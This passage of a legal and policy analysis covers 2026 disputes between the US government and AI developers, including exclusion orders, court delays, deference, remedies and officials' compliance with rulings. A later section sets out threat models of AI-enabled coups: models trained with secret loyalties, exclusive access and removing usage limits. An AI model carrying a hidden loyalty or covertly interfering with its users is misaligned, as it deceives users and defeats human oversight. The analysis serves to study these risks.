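| 25 percent chance of a second demand for $40 million | – | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$99 million** | **$50 million** |

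Larch should settle if it considers only money. Even if it were certain to win, fighting would cost $65 million, because a judgment would not bring back the customers who left while Larch waited for it.

A faster ruling would help Larch more than a stronger legal argument. If a judge blocked the exclusion within days and Larch lost only $15 million of business, suing would cost $54 million, and the choice between suing and settling would be close. If Larch also had a 95 percent chance of winning, the cost would fall to $37 million and it should sue. It should also sue if it is sure the Secretary will demand the same amount two more times, because settling would then cost $120 million.

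Nine of the law firms settled even though they had very strong cases and the courts acted quickly. One explanation is that temporary orders did not reassure the firms' clients, as Karp said. The price was also modest for the largest firms. Kirkland & Ellis's pledge equalled roughly 1.4 percent of its 2024 revenue of about $8.8 billion, and free work costs a firm less than its billing rates suggest.

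The four firms that sued may have expected more demands, or valued their independence more. A litigation firm such as Susman Godfrey, in particular, attracts clients by being willing to fight powerful opponents.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of Larch's choice on other suppliers. Each settlement makes the next threat more believable, which harms companies that have no say in Larch's decision. If all the suppliers refused to settle, the Secretary could hardly exclude them all, because his department would have nobody left to buy from. But each would save money by settling first, and a competitor might welcome the chance to take Larch's contract.

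## How much court review changes: delay, deference, remedies and compliance

The table shows the time from the day the government announced or imposed a measure to the first court order in the target's favour. It includes orders that required officials to hear the target but left the measure in force.

| Case | Was APA review available? | Days to first court relief | Ground of decision | Remedy | Outcome |
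|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Council of Resistance | Similar review under the terrorism statute | 609 (October 8, 1999 to June 8, 2001) | Due process | Sent back; label left in force | Designated again in October 2001 |
| Ralls | No; constitutional claims only | 655 (September 28, 2012 to July 15, 2014) | Due process | Sent back; order left in force | Government disclosed documents; the parties later settled |
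| Xiaomi | Yes | 57 (January 14 to March 12, 2021) | Weak evidence and explanation | Preliminary injunction | Pentagon agreed to remove the label |
| Hesai | Yes | 672 (October 15, 2024 to August 18, 2026) | Due process | Sent back; label left in force | Still listed |
| Anthropic, section 3252 | Yes | 27 (February 27 to March 26, 2026) | Statute, reasons, due process and speech | Injunction, then vacatur | Designation cancelled |
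| Anthropic, section 4713 | Only in the D.C. Circuit | None; upheld after 205 days | Court found the exclusion lawful | None | In force; rehearing request pending in late November |
| Anthropic, June export order | No | None | No ruling | None | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |
| Law-firm orders | No; constitutional claims only | 1 to 6 | Mainly speech | Temporary, then permanent blocks | All four firms that sued won in the district court; the government appealed |

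The short waits all ended when a district judge blocked a measure before deciding the whole case. Ralls and Hesai waited almost two years because they lost in district court and won only on appeal.

Anthropic's two designations show how much an early order matters. Judge Lin reached her final judgment 181 days after Hegseth's post, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 205 days after Anthropic received the notice of exclusion. But Lin had suspended one designation for most of that time, while the other applied throughout.

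These cases are not a representative sample. Most made new law, and they exclude companies that gave in without suing, since those disputes produced no ruling. Anthropic did not challenge the export order, which is partly why no court granted relief from it.

These delays are long compared with the time between model releases. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026 and released Fable 5 63 days later, on June 9. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 17 days after that. One interval does not establish a rate, but a case as long as Hesai's would last more than ten times as long as the 63-day gap between Anthropic's two dates. By the time a court ruled, the company might no longer sell the product that started the dispute. Even the 18-day export restriction lasted more than a quarter as long as that gap.

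### Clearances, terrorist groups and a travel ban

To grant an early order, a judge usually has to doubt the government's account of a danger before seeing all the evidence. Many judges hesitate to do so because of three Supreme Court decisions.

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether he deserved the clearance. The justices thought an outside body was badly placed to second-guess a "predictive judgment" about whether somebody might betray a secret.

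The government cites *Egan* to argue that courts cannot review its decision to take away the law firms' security clearances. But that case concerned the powers Congress had given an appeals board, and Egan's constitutional rights were not at issue. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA technician bring constitutional claims.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) involved a constitutional right. American activists wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups, one Kurdish and one Sri Lankan, to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. A federal law made that training a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 as applied to the activists. The Court accepted the government's view that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence, give it legitimacy and strain relations with allies. It did not require hard proof,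 because officials often have to act on incomplete information about an evolving threat.

Justice Breyer objected in dissent that nobody had shown how lessons in international law would help terrorists. The majority insisted that it had not abandoned its own role, and it limited its ruling in two ways that matter to American companies: the activists could still speak independently in a group's favour, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could extend the same ban to support for domestic organisations.

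*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned a policy suspected of having a bad motive. During his first campaign, Donald Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. As president, he issued three successive restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The Court upheld the third by five votes to four. It considered his statements, but asked only whether the policy could plausibly rest on security concerns independent of those statements. The third restriction's text did not mention religion, and several agencies had first reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travellers.

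A government that wants to exclude an AI company could follow the travel ban's example by using neutral language and having several agencies study the question first. Hegseth did neither in February 2026. But the analogy is limited because *Hawaii* concerned the admission of foreigners, where courts have long given presidents unusual freedom. The year after *Hawaii*, in the census case, the Court rejected a contrived explanation for an ordinary domestic decision.

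### Facts, predictions and the meaning of statutes

Courts can defer to the executive's factual judgments or to its readings of the law. *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), by the law professor Robert Chesney, treats these as separate problems. The Anthropic cases raised both factual and legal questions, and also involved a prediction.

Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude on a Pentagon network is a question of present fact. An engineer can explain the answer, and a judge can compare that explanation with the government's. Officials may know more than the court at first, but they can reduce that difference by submitting their evidence, in secret if necessary. Courts have little reason to defer to an agency that gets such a fact wrong, and Lin found that Michael's memorandum did.

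No document can settle whether Anthropic would secretly train its own values into a future model. Courts have a much stronger reason to defer to the Pentagon on this prediction, because judges cannot test it and the military would suffer the consequences of a mistake. But the prediction still depends on facts, and it would deserve more weight if Anthropic had a record of concealing changes from customers than if the company had merely refused a contract term in public.

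Whether openly enforcing a restriction counts as "manipulating" a product is a question of law, and since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to answer such questions themselves. The D.C. Circuit did so using dictionaries, and its broad definition of "manipulate" contributed much to the government's victory. Reducing deference would not have changed that part of the ruling, because Anthropic needed the judges to read the statute differently.

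### The argument for deference and the reply

In *Egan* and *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court assumed that officials know more about threats than judges do. *Remand and Dialogue* (2021), a study of what happens when courts send cases back to agencies, describes expertise as perhaps the main policy reason for letting an agency decide first. The military has engineers who test AI systems and officers who have used them in combat, while few judges have either kind of experience.

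This argument assumes that the experts studied the question. *Remand and Dialogue* also lists the agency's deliberative process among the reasons for deference. The Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic was hurried, and a judge who deferred to it would have been relying on a negotiator's opinion.

Secrecy is another reason for caution, because a judge who sees only the public evidence may underestimate a threat that the agency learned of from a source it cannot reveal. In the section 3252 case, however, the government filed its whole record publicly. Courts can also read classified evidence privately, as the D.C. Circuit told the district court to do in DJI's case.

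Presidents also answer to voters, unlike federal judges, who serve for life. If a president removes a useful AI system from the military and soldiers die, the public can blame him. But voters cannot judge a decision they do not know about, such as a private request to delay a model. They are also unlikely to choose a president based on how he treated one supplier, so elections do little to protect an individual company.

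A brief for 149 former federal and state judges supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed it, the brief argues that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, and that the government may not label an American business a supply chain risk over a contract dispute.

The first proposition is sound but was not enough to win, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion and read the statute differently. The general principle helps a company most when the government claims that a court cannot review the matter at all, as it has with the law firms' clearances.

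Wrongly blocking a security measure could also do more harm than wrongly upholding one, because the first mistake could lead to deaths while the second usually costs a company money. That is a better reason for courts to write careful orders than to refuse relief. Lin reduced the risk by letting the Pentagon stop using Claude while she blocked the wider penalties.

### Whether deference decides cases

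Studies of many cases suggest that the official standard of deference matters less than lawyers' arguments about it imply. *Deference Realities* (2026) classified a large set of rulings using language models trained on cases labelled by legal experts. It found no consistent association between the deference rule in force and how often agencies won. Moving from an earlier rule to *Chevron*, for example, did not appear to change agencies' win rate much.

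The Center for Progressive Reform examined lower-court decisions in the 14 months after *Loper Bright* and described an emerging view that the ruling had changed judges' rhetoric more than their results. But agencies' win rate could stay the same even if the ruling had changed their behaviour, because when courts become stricter, agencies may take fewer legal risks and challengers may bring weaker cases.

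Emergencies may also increase courts' deference to the executive less than expected. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has argued that procedural limits on agencies are largely a fiction during national emergencies. *Regulatory Pluralism* (2023) tested this claim statistically and did not find substantial deference to the executive. It found instead that litigants chose courts where they expected to do well.

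Anthropic could choose to challenge the section 3252 designation in San Francisco, but it had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. If venue matters as much as that study suggests, the government gains an advantage just by using a statute that gives the company no choice of court. However, the D.C. Circuit has also ruled against the executive in important cases.

### What agencies do after they lose

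Winning a case does not necessarily change what the agency does. Schuck and Elliott (1990) observed in *To the Chevron Station* that administrative lawyers generally assume a court's ruling controls the agency's later behaviour, and they set out to test that assumption.

One study examined cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s. Agencies made major changes in about 40 percent of them, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* (Daugirdas 2005) reports that agency proceedings in the study took 17 months on average. Almost two-thirds finished within a year, but one in ten was still pending nearly five years after the ruling.

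Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of persuading a court to send its case back to the agency, and a 40 percent chance of a major change after that. Its overall chance of a major change is 24 percent, so a lawyer's estimate of winning in court can overstate the company's chance of getting what it wants. The example is crude, because a strong legal argument may also persuade the agency, and the 40 percent figure covers many kinds of decisions from four decades ago.

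The column in Notice & Comment reports that a brief search found no comparable recent data. It describes a case in which UPS challenged the postal regulator's pricing formula. The regulator lost, readopted the same formula with a revised explanation and then won. UPS went to the D.C. Circuit at least twice without changing the formula. Decades of data on veterans' benefits cases show a similar pattern. The reviewing court leaves the merits undecided in about 80 percent of the cases it sends back, which has made the process much slower without raising the rate at which officials grant claims.

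Leaving a decision in force while the agency reconsiders it makes delay more likely. Daugirdas surveyed regulations that the D.C. Circuit left in force in the decade after it set out its current test for doing so in 1993. Agencies generally responded slowly, and sometimes not at all. They had little reason to hurry because they could keep enforcing the rule the court had found defective.

Hesai is now in that position. If the Pentagon took the old average of 17 months, the company would get a new decision in January 2028, more than three years after the listing it challenged. Challenging the June 2026 listing separately could be faster but would require another lawsuit.

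Cancelling a decision can also do harm. Daugirdas cites an estimate by the federal road safety agency that a court's cancellation of an earlier car safety rule led to thousands of deaths. A court worried about such harm can leave the decision in force but set a deadline for the agency to act. The D.C. Circuit did this in the People's Mojahedin case in 2012, giving the State Department four months to decide, and the department met the deadline. *Remand and Dialogue* lists 13 tools available to judges, including keeping control of the case and requiring the agency to report what it decided.

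Daugirdas found that the D.C. Circuit did not leave rules in force when they violated the governing statute. An AI company that wins because the agency violated the statute therefore has a much better chance of lasting relief than one that wins only an opportunity to respond.

### Whom an injunction protects

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to recognise the citizenship of some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Several district judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that these "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts. An injunction should go no further than giving the people who sued complete relief, even if that incidentally helps others. The Court did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful.

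*CASA* does little to limit the relief a company can get when the government has singled it out. Complete relief for Anthropic meant stopping each agency it had sued from enforcing the president's ban against the company. Defence contractors also benefited because they could resume business with Anthropic, but the order still protected a single plaintiff.

General policies are different. If the Pentagon adopted an unlawful contract clause for every AI supplier and one developer won an injunction against it, the Pentagon could still impose the clause on that developer's competitors. Each competitor would have to sue separately and risk its relations with the government. Similarly, even before *CASA*, Perkins Coie's early court victory did not stop the president from issuing four more orders against law firms.

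Companies sometimes avoid this problem with a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a whole group. But federal rules require the class to be too large for its members to sue together conveniently, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. A trade association could instead sue on behalf of its members, as the American Bar Association has done for lawyers.

Vacatur may be the most useful alternative, because a cancelled policy no longer applies to anyone. *CASA* expressly left open whether the APA lets courts cancel agency policies. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* predicts that challengers will seek vacatur more often, just as its legal status may become less secure. The government has begun to argue that the APA does not authorise vacatur. If the Supreme Court agreed, courts could still issue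 an injunction against a designation aimed at one company, but a single developer could no longer get an unlawful rule cancelled for the whole industry.

### How often officials disobey

These remedies depend on officials obeying them. Several organisations have counted violations since January 2025, and their figures differ enormously because they count different things:

- **Findings in policy cases.** Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reports an Associated Press review of court records. In the administration's first 15 months, district judges ruled that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions.
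- **Judges' concerns.** Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), which its editors updated in 2026, lists 34 cases outside the recent wave of immigration detention petitions. It includes strong criticism as well as formal findings.
- **Accusations.** In July 2025 the Washington Post found that the administration had faced accusations of defying an order in more than a third of 165 cases it had lost, according to the Revolving Door Project (2025). An accusation may turn out to be wrong, so this share should be higher than a count of findings.
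- **Immigration detention.** Pompilio (2026), in *1,444 Cases*, counts petitions in which the government failed to comply with an order. She had listed 300 in April.

Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* describes the method behind the last figure. Her team used Claude to write programs that searched court dockets, and a person then checked every case. Part of the increase since April may therefore reflect better searching. Each case counts once, however many orders officials violated, and some violations were as minor as a missing document.

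The government itself has confirmed some of the problem. A New Jersey judge told the Justice Department to review 547 detention petitions filed over about three months, and Courthouse News Service reports that the department found more than 50 additional violations, including missed deadlines for bond hearings.

The policy cases are a better guide for AI companies than the detention cases, in which overloaded officials had to answer thousands of urgent petitions. By the Associated Press's count, judges found no violation in about seven of every eight lawsuits. The number of violations is still extraordinary, since former judges and scholars told Thanawala they could recall only a few during the whole term of any other recent administration.

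The administration's defenders point to its record on appeal. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. A lawyer at a conservative advocacy group said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". That record is a fair criticism of some of the original orders, but it does not excuse disobeying them, because an order binds the parties until a court suspends it. A White House spokeswoman promised to obey "lawful" rulings, a qualification that could let officials decide for themselves which rulings to obey.

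Agencies can also violate a court order without openly defying it. In one of the 31 lawsuits, a judge had stopped Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for disaster funds. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the order. The judge called this "ham-handed" and found that it violated the order.

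The Pentagon's second removal memorandum raises a similar suspicion, although Lin's order may have allowed it.

If officials disobey a court order, a judge can hold them in contempt. The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017) describes how the law professor Nicholas Parrillo searched thousands of cases for such findings. He found more than 80 opinions with a contempt finding against a federal agency or its officials. Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and appeals courts consistently blocked the fines.

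Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, written before 2025, argues that contempt findings seem to work even without penalties, because officials and their lawyers find them shameful. Shame restrains officials less when their superiors praise them for fighting judges, but it may still influence career lawyers, who have professional reputations to protect. Just Security reports that judges in Minnesota used publicity similarly when they compiled a list of violated orders in immigration cases.

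### Whether judges still believe the government

Courts traditionally presume that officials act properly and give their real reasons, unless clear evidence shows otherwise. This "presumption of regularity" helps an agency accused of pretext because it can stop a company from obtaining officials' emails and can end a weak case early.

By March 2026 Just Security had collected 90 cases in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements, and 91 in which they found its actions arbitrary and capricious. A case can appear in more than one category. The study did not compare these cases with those under earlier administrations, so it cannot show by itself how much trust has fallen. ProPublica used a narrower test and found more than 40 cases that explicitly mentioned the presumption of regularity, among hundreds in which judges criticised Justice Department lawyers.

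Ascher (2026), in *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, sees an opportunity here for people challenging the administration. A company might persuade a sceptical judge to order the release of documents or examine a sworn statement more closely. That could matter a great deal in a dispute over an AI model, where officials often control the only evidence of the alleged danger.

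However, a judge who distrusts the government in general may still rule for it in a particular case. In August 2025 Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the president might have forfeited the presumption after only six months. Yet that year he also upheld the Pentagon's listings of Hesai and DJI. The companies still had to show what was wrong with the files on them, and he thought the Pentagon had enough evidence.

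## What this means for the concentration of power

Blacklists and export orders can cost a company a great deal of money. Some researchers worry about the larger danger that a president, a military commander or the head of an AI company could use AI to take power that nobody else can check. The APA, though not written to prevent coups, regulates some of the powers that anyone planning one might need, such as control over which AI the government buys and who else may use it.

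### How AI could help a small group take power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove much of this restraint by doing those people's jobs. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they identify three risk factors:

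- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup.

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of a study it published, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits, and warns that even established democracies are at risk. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three forms of coup: one that uses the existing armed forces, one by a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and one in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

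Dario Amodei raised similar concerns in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published a month before Hegseth's ultimatum. He warned that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei listed autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda and AI strategic advice as tools a ruler could abuse. The first two are the uses Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. He thought democracies needed powerful AI to defend themselves, but feared their governments could use it against their own citizens. He also thought AI companies might abuse these tools.

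Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so these works reason about what future AI would make possible. Together with the disputes of 2026, they suggest four routes to unchecked power:

- **Exclusive access:** a small group gets the most capable models and keeps them from everyone else.
- **Removal of usage limits:** officials obtain models that will do whatever they order.
- **Secret loyalties:** somebody trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users.
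- **Crippling developers:** officials damage the companies that refuse to help, which leaves the field to those that cooperate.

### Exclusive access

The voluntary framework of June 2026, which lets officials test new models first, could lead to the government having exclusive access to them. Early testing is sensible, and the 30-day limit is short. But officials could ask for further delays, or use an export letter to keep a model off the market.

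Ordinary APA review would offer little protection, because a request is usually not final agency action and Congress has exempted export decisions from it. The developer could bring a constitutional claim, but it might be happy with the arrangement or even be part of the plot. A customer could sue, as Legion LegalTech did over Fable, but only if it knew that officials were withholding something. Journalists could request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts properly classified material.

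Opposition politicians would have the most reason to worry, and they have no general right to use or inspect a model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. A statute that gave congressional committees access at the same time as the executive would probably protect the opposition better than a right to sue.

### Removing limits on use

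The Pentagon argued that it had the authority to decide whether and how to use Claude, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon does not need to hold a hearing before demanding an "any lawful use" clause, and a company that accepts the clause has no penalty to challenge. The government's lawyers are then the first to decide which uses are lawful.

A developer could sue if officials punished it for refusing to supply the government or used the Defense Production Act to force it to. A judge could block such an order within days, though the Act's broad wording about national defence would encourage judges to defer to the government. People under government surveillance would find it much harder to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers and activists who feared surveillance because they could not show that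 it was certainly impending. If surveillance were kept secret, most of the people who might challenge it would therefore be unable to sue.

Company limits are also a weak barrier when the government has several suppliers. If five developers each have a 70 percent chance of refusing an abusive demand and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only about 17 percent. It would be lower if officials had already punished one company for refusing.

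### Secret loyalties

Planting a secret loyalty in a government model is close to what Congress had in mind when it wrote the supply chain statutes. An agency that found such a loyalty could exclude the model and would have a good argument for doing so before giving notice.

These statutes leave the decision to agency heads, which doesn't help if the model is secretly loyal to one of them. Nobody else would have the evidence to sue, and a court can't order officials to remove a loyalty that nobody has found. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing models for secret loyalties, and an audit would have to come before any lawsuit. To detect a plot inside the government, the auditors would need access to the model and its training records, and someone other than the suspected official would have to appoint them.

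### Crippling developers that refuse

Administrative law is most useful against attacks on a company, because the target knows what happened and has a strong reason to sue. But officials can act before a court does, as they did with the section 4713 exclusion and the June export order, and a company may find that settling costs less than litigating until it wins.

The consequences go beyond the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that no single project controls those systems. An administration that excludes every supplier with firm limits may still have several suppliers, but they will be less independent.

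### Gradual pressure and sudden seizure

Officials who gradually concentrate power have to make many separate decisions, and each may produce a document that someone can challenge. Courts can slow that process and make it public, but they are less able to end it, because a government that loses under one law can often rely on another. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Emil Michael insisted that the label still applied after a judge ruled against it. His claim had some basis, because the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

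Courts could do much less to stop a sudden seizure of power. WilmerHale obtained its first order within a day, which is about as fast as litigation gets, but a group that already controlled military AI might need only hours. A judge would also depend on the US marshals to enforce the order, and they work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. President Truman returned the steel mills when the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952, but someone staging a coup would already have decided to disobey the courts.

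A ruling that an order was illegal could still encourage soldiers, engineers and officials to refuse it. That works only while the plotters need those people. If AI systems had taken over most of their jobs, fewer people could act on the ruling.

Administrative law can do the most good before a crisis, by helping to keep several capable developers in business and by forcing officials to give their reasons in writing. It can't substitute for military and civilian institutions that refuse illegal orders.

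### Should companies be able to limit the armed forces?

The America First Policy Institute argues that the greater danger comes from the companies. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, it said that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and he agrees with Lin that "national security" should not end judicial review. But he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

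Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove a developer's chief executive. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their tools will do. If each supplier had its own rules, they might have to plan around the moral views of several companies.

The literature on AI-enabled coups strengthens this argument because it treats the leaders of AI projects as people who might seize power. A developer could begin with two limits that many people support, then add others that serve its own interests. If courts made that developer very hard to remove as a supplier, they could end up protecting the people who pose the danger.

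One reply is that refusing to help is a much smaller power than commanding an army. Anthropic could withhold Claude for certain tasks, but it could not order a strike or stop a competitor from assisting with one. The Pentagon had other suppliers. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. According to MeriTalk, Lin's judgment also left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic by lawful means, so the company had no right to remain a supplier.

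This reply becomes weaker as one developer gets further ahead. If that developer led by several years, its refusal could amount to a veto. The government would then have a good reason to develop alternatives or ask Congress for a specific power to compel supply. The government would have less reason to damage the developer's business with banks and other civilian customers, because that would not make the military less dependent.

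Elected control includes legislators as well as the president, so a secretary who goes beyond a statute is overriding elected officials. Voters may also want limits. In a poll by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. The poll doesn't show that they want a company to enforce such limits.

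The institute is right that a contract is a poor way to settle such questions. A developer can drop its limits when its management changes or a competitor undercuts it, and the public has no say. That is a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but it doesn't justify punishing a company that declined to sell without them.

### When procedure delays safety rules

Procedures that protect a company from a vindictive official also protect one that is selling something dangerous. Suppose a regulator learns that a popular model helps amateurs attack hospital computers. The developer could demand the evidence, ask for 30 days to reply, object that the regulator ignored similar models, and seek an injunction. *Loper Bright* would help it argue that an old statute does not cover a new danger. If David Sacks's account of the Fable jailbreak was right, a full hearing in June would have left a working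 cyber weapon available throughout.

Existing law deals with part of this problem. Officials may act first in a real emergency if they can explain the urgency, and a court can leave a flawed safety measure in force while the agency corrects it. The duty to give reasons can also protect safety rules, as it did in *State Farm*.

Delay is harder to avoid when a danger is serious but uncertain and develops over years. A regulator that wanted every frontier model tested before release might spend a long time writing the rule and defending it in court, while the models changed. Congress could shorten the process by giving a safety agency a specific power to suspend a model for a few weeks, with a quick hearing afterwards. Such a suspension would be faster than an ordinary rule and easier to check than a secret understanding with the White House.

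### Possible repairs to existing law

Congress could require agencies to warn a domestic company before excluding it, show it the unclassified evidence and consider its reply. Section 4713 already requires notice in ordinary cases, so a reform would have to narrow the exception for urgent ones. Congress could require officials who claim urgency to give specific facts about the supplier, and provide that a later hearing does not excuse an unjustified failure to hold an earlier one. An official who has already decided may still ignore the reply, but the company would at least have time to go to court before its customers left.

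Limiting section 4713 to hostile conduct would reverse the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate". An agency could still exclude a saboteur, and it could respond to a product's announced restrictions by choosing another product or telling its contractors to do so.

But intent is hard to prove, especially when someone has hidden a loyalty inside a model. Congress might do better to make the test a risk of *covert* interference, whatever the motive. That test would cover a well-meaning engineer who secretly changed a military model, but not a company that published its terms. Congress may not need to act if the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts Judge Henderson's reading.

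Congress could restore review under the Administrative Procedure Act when the Commerce Department restricts exports of a single American company's product, and keep the exemption for general controls on a country or technology. The company could then argue that the department had misread the law or given no adequate reason, without having to prove that the department had violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Officials might respond by writing general rules that in practice affected only one developer, so the availability of review would have to depend on an order's effect as well as its wording.

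The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took more than six months. Congress could speed up review by making the exclusion of a domestic company expire after 60 days unless a court found it likely to be lawful. Delay would then hurt the government too. But hurried judges might defer more to the government, or a hostile supplier might regain access because a court was busy. Letting judges extend the deadline for a stated reason would reduce the second risk.

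These four changes mainly address the crippling of developers, and the export reform would also make it harder to keep a model exclusive. None of them would help much with secret loyalties or a sudden seizure.

### Bills on blacklisting and military AI

Soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to ban the blacklisting of companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes a legislator's objection that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI.

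Most of the other proposals would limit what the military may do with AI.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act amendment | Liccardo | Stops agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology | Failed in committee |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI nuclear launch decisions, domestic surveillance and lethal force without appropriate human judgment; the last ban can be waived | Senate committee's defence bill includes similar bans |
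| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of AI weapons | Basis of a section in the Senate committee's defence bill |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Human control through design, training and testing | Large parts are in the Senate committee's defence bill |
| HALO Act | Schiff | An accountable human commander, records and whistleblower protection | Introduced |
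| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Bans AI nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced |
| House bill on AI weapons | Beyer and Barrett | Puts human oversight requirements into federal law | Announced in July |

*AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI. Her bill is the closest match to Anthropic's two prohibitions. Gizmodo and NOTUS describe the Schiff and Gillibrand bills, and Axios's *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) covers the House bill.

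The most likely legislative vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted a framework based largely on the Coons and Reed bill. It would require that commanders be able to supervise and stop an AI weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of how the weapon selected targets. Just Security reports that the committee's version would also ban the three uses in Slotkin's bill, but without the waiver her bill includes.

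The House version is weaker. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and set up a programme for reporting AI failures. An amendment listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* would make the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its reports on the directive.

Two provisions concern government pressure on companies. One, according to the account of Lin's July hearing, would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. The other, in the Senate committee's bill, would create a board to oversee the Pentagon's investments in private companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Deals like the one with Intel would then get more scrutiny if the Pentagon were the buyer.

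The House passed its bill on July 22, largely along party lines. Democrats were holding up the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. As of early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed no compromise text. Congress often finishes the bill in December or January, so it could still enact, change or drop these provisions.

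Statutory limits would help with the second route, the removal of usage limits, because an "any lawful use" clause does not cover a use that Congress has banned. They would also address the complaint that a company was making public policy. But the Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. A ban would meet Amodei's main concern only if it covered the analysis of personal data that the government can legally buy. Because these limits would apply only to the Pentagon, a president could give the same work to a civilian agency.

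Enforcement is another weak point. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who would rather have Congress vote before the military uses a risky system than let presidents waive the rules. The Senate text relies heavily on the Pentagon's own testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. People under secret surveillance would struggle to prove standing even if they had a private right to sue, so Congress would also need inspectors with access to the systems and a duty to report violations to its committees.
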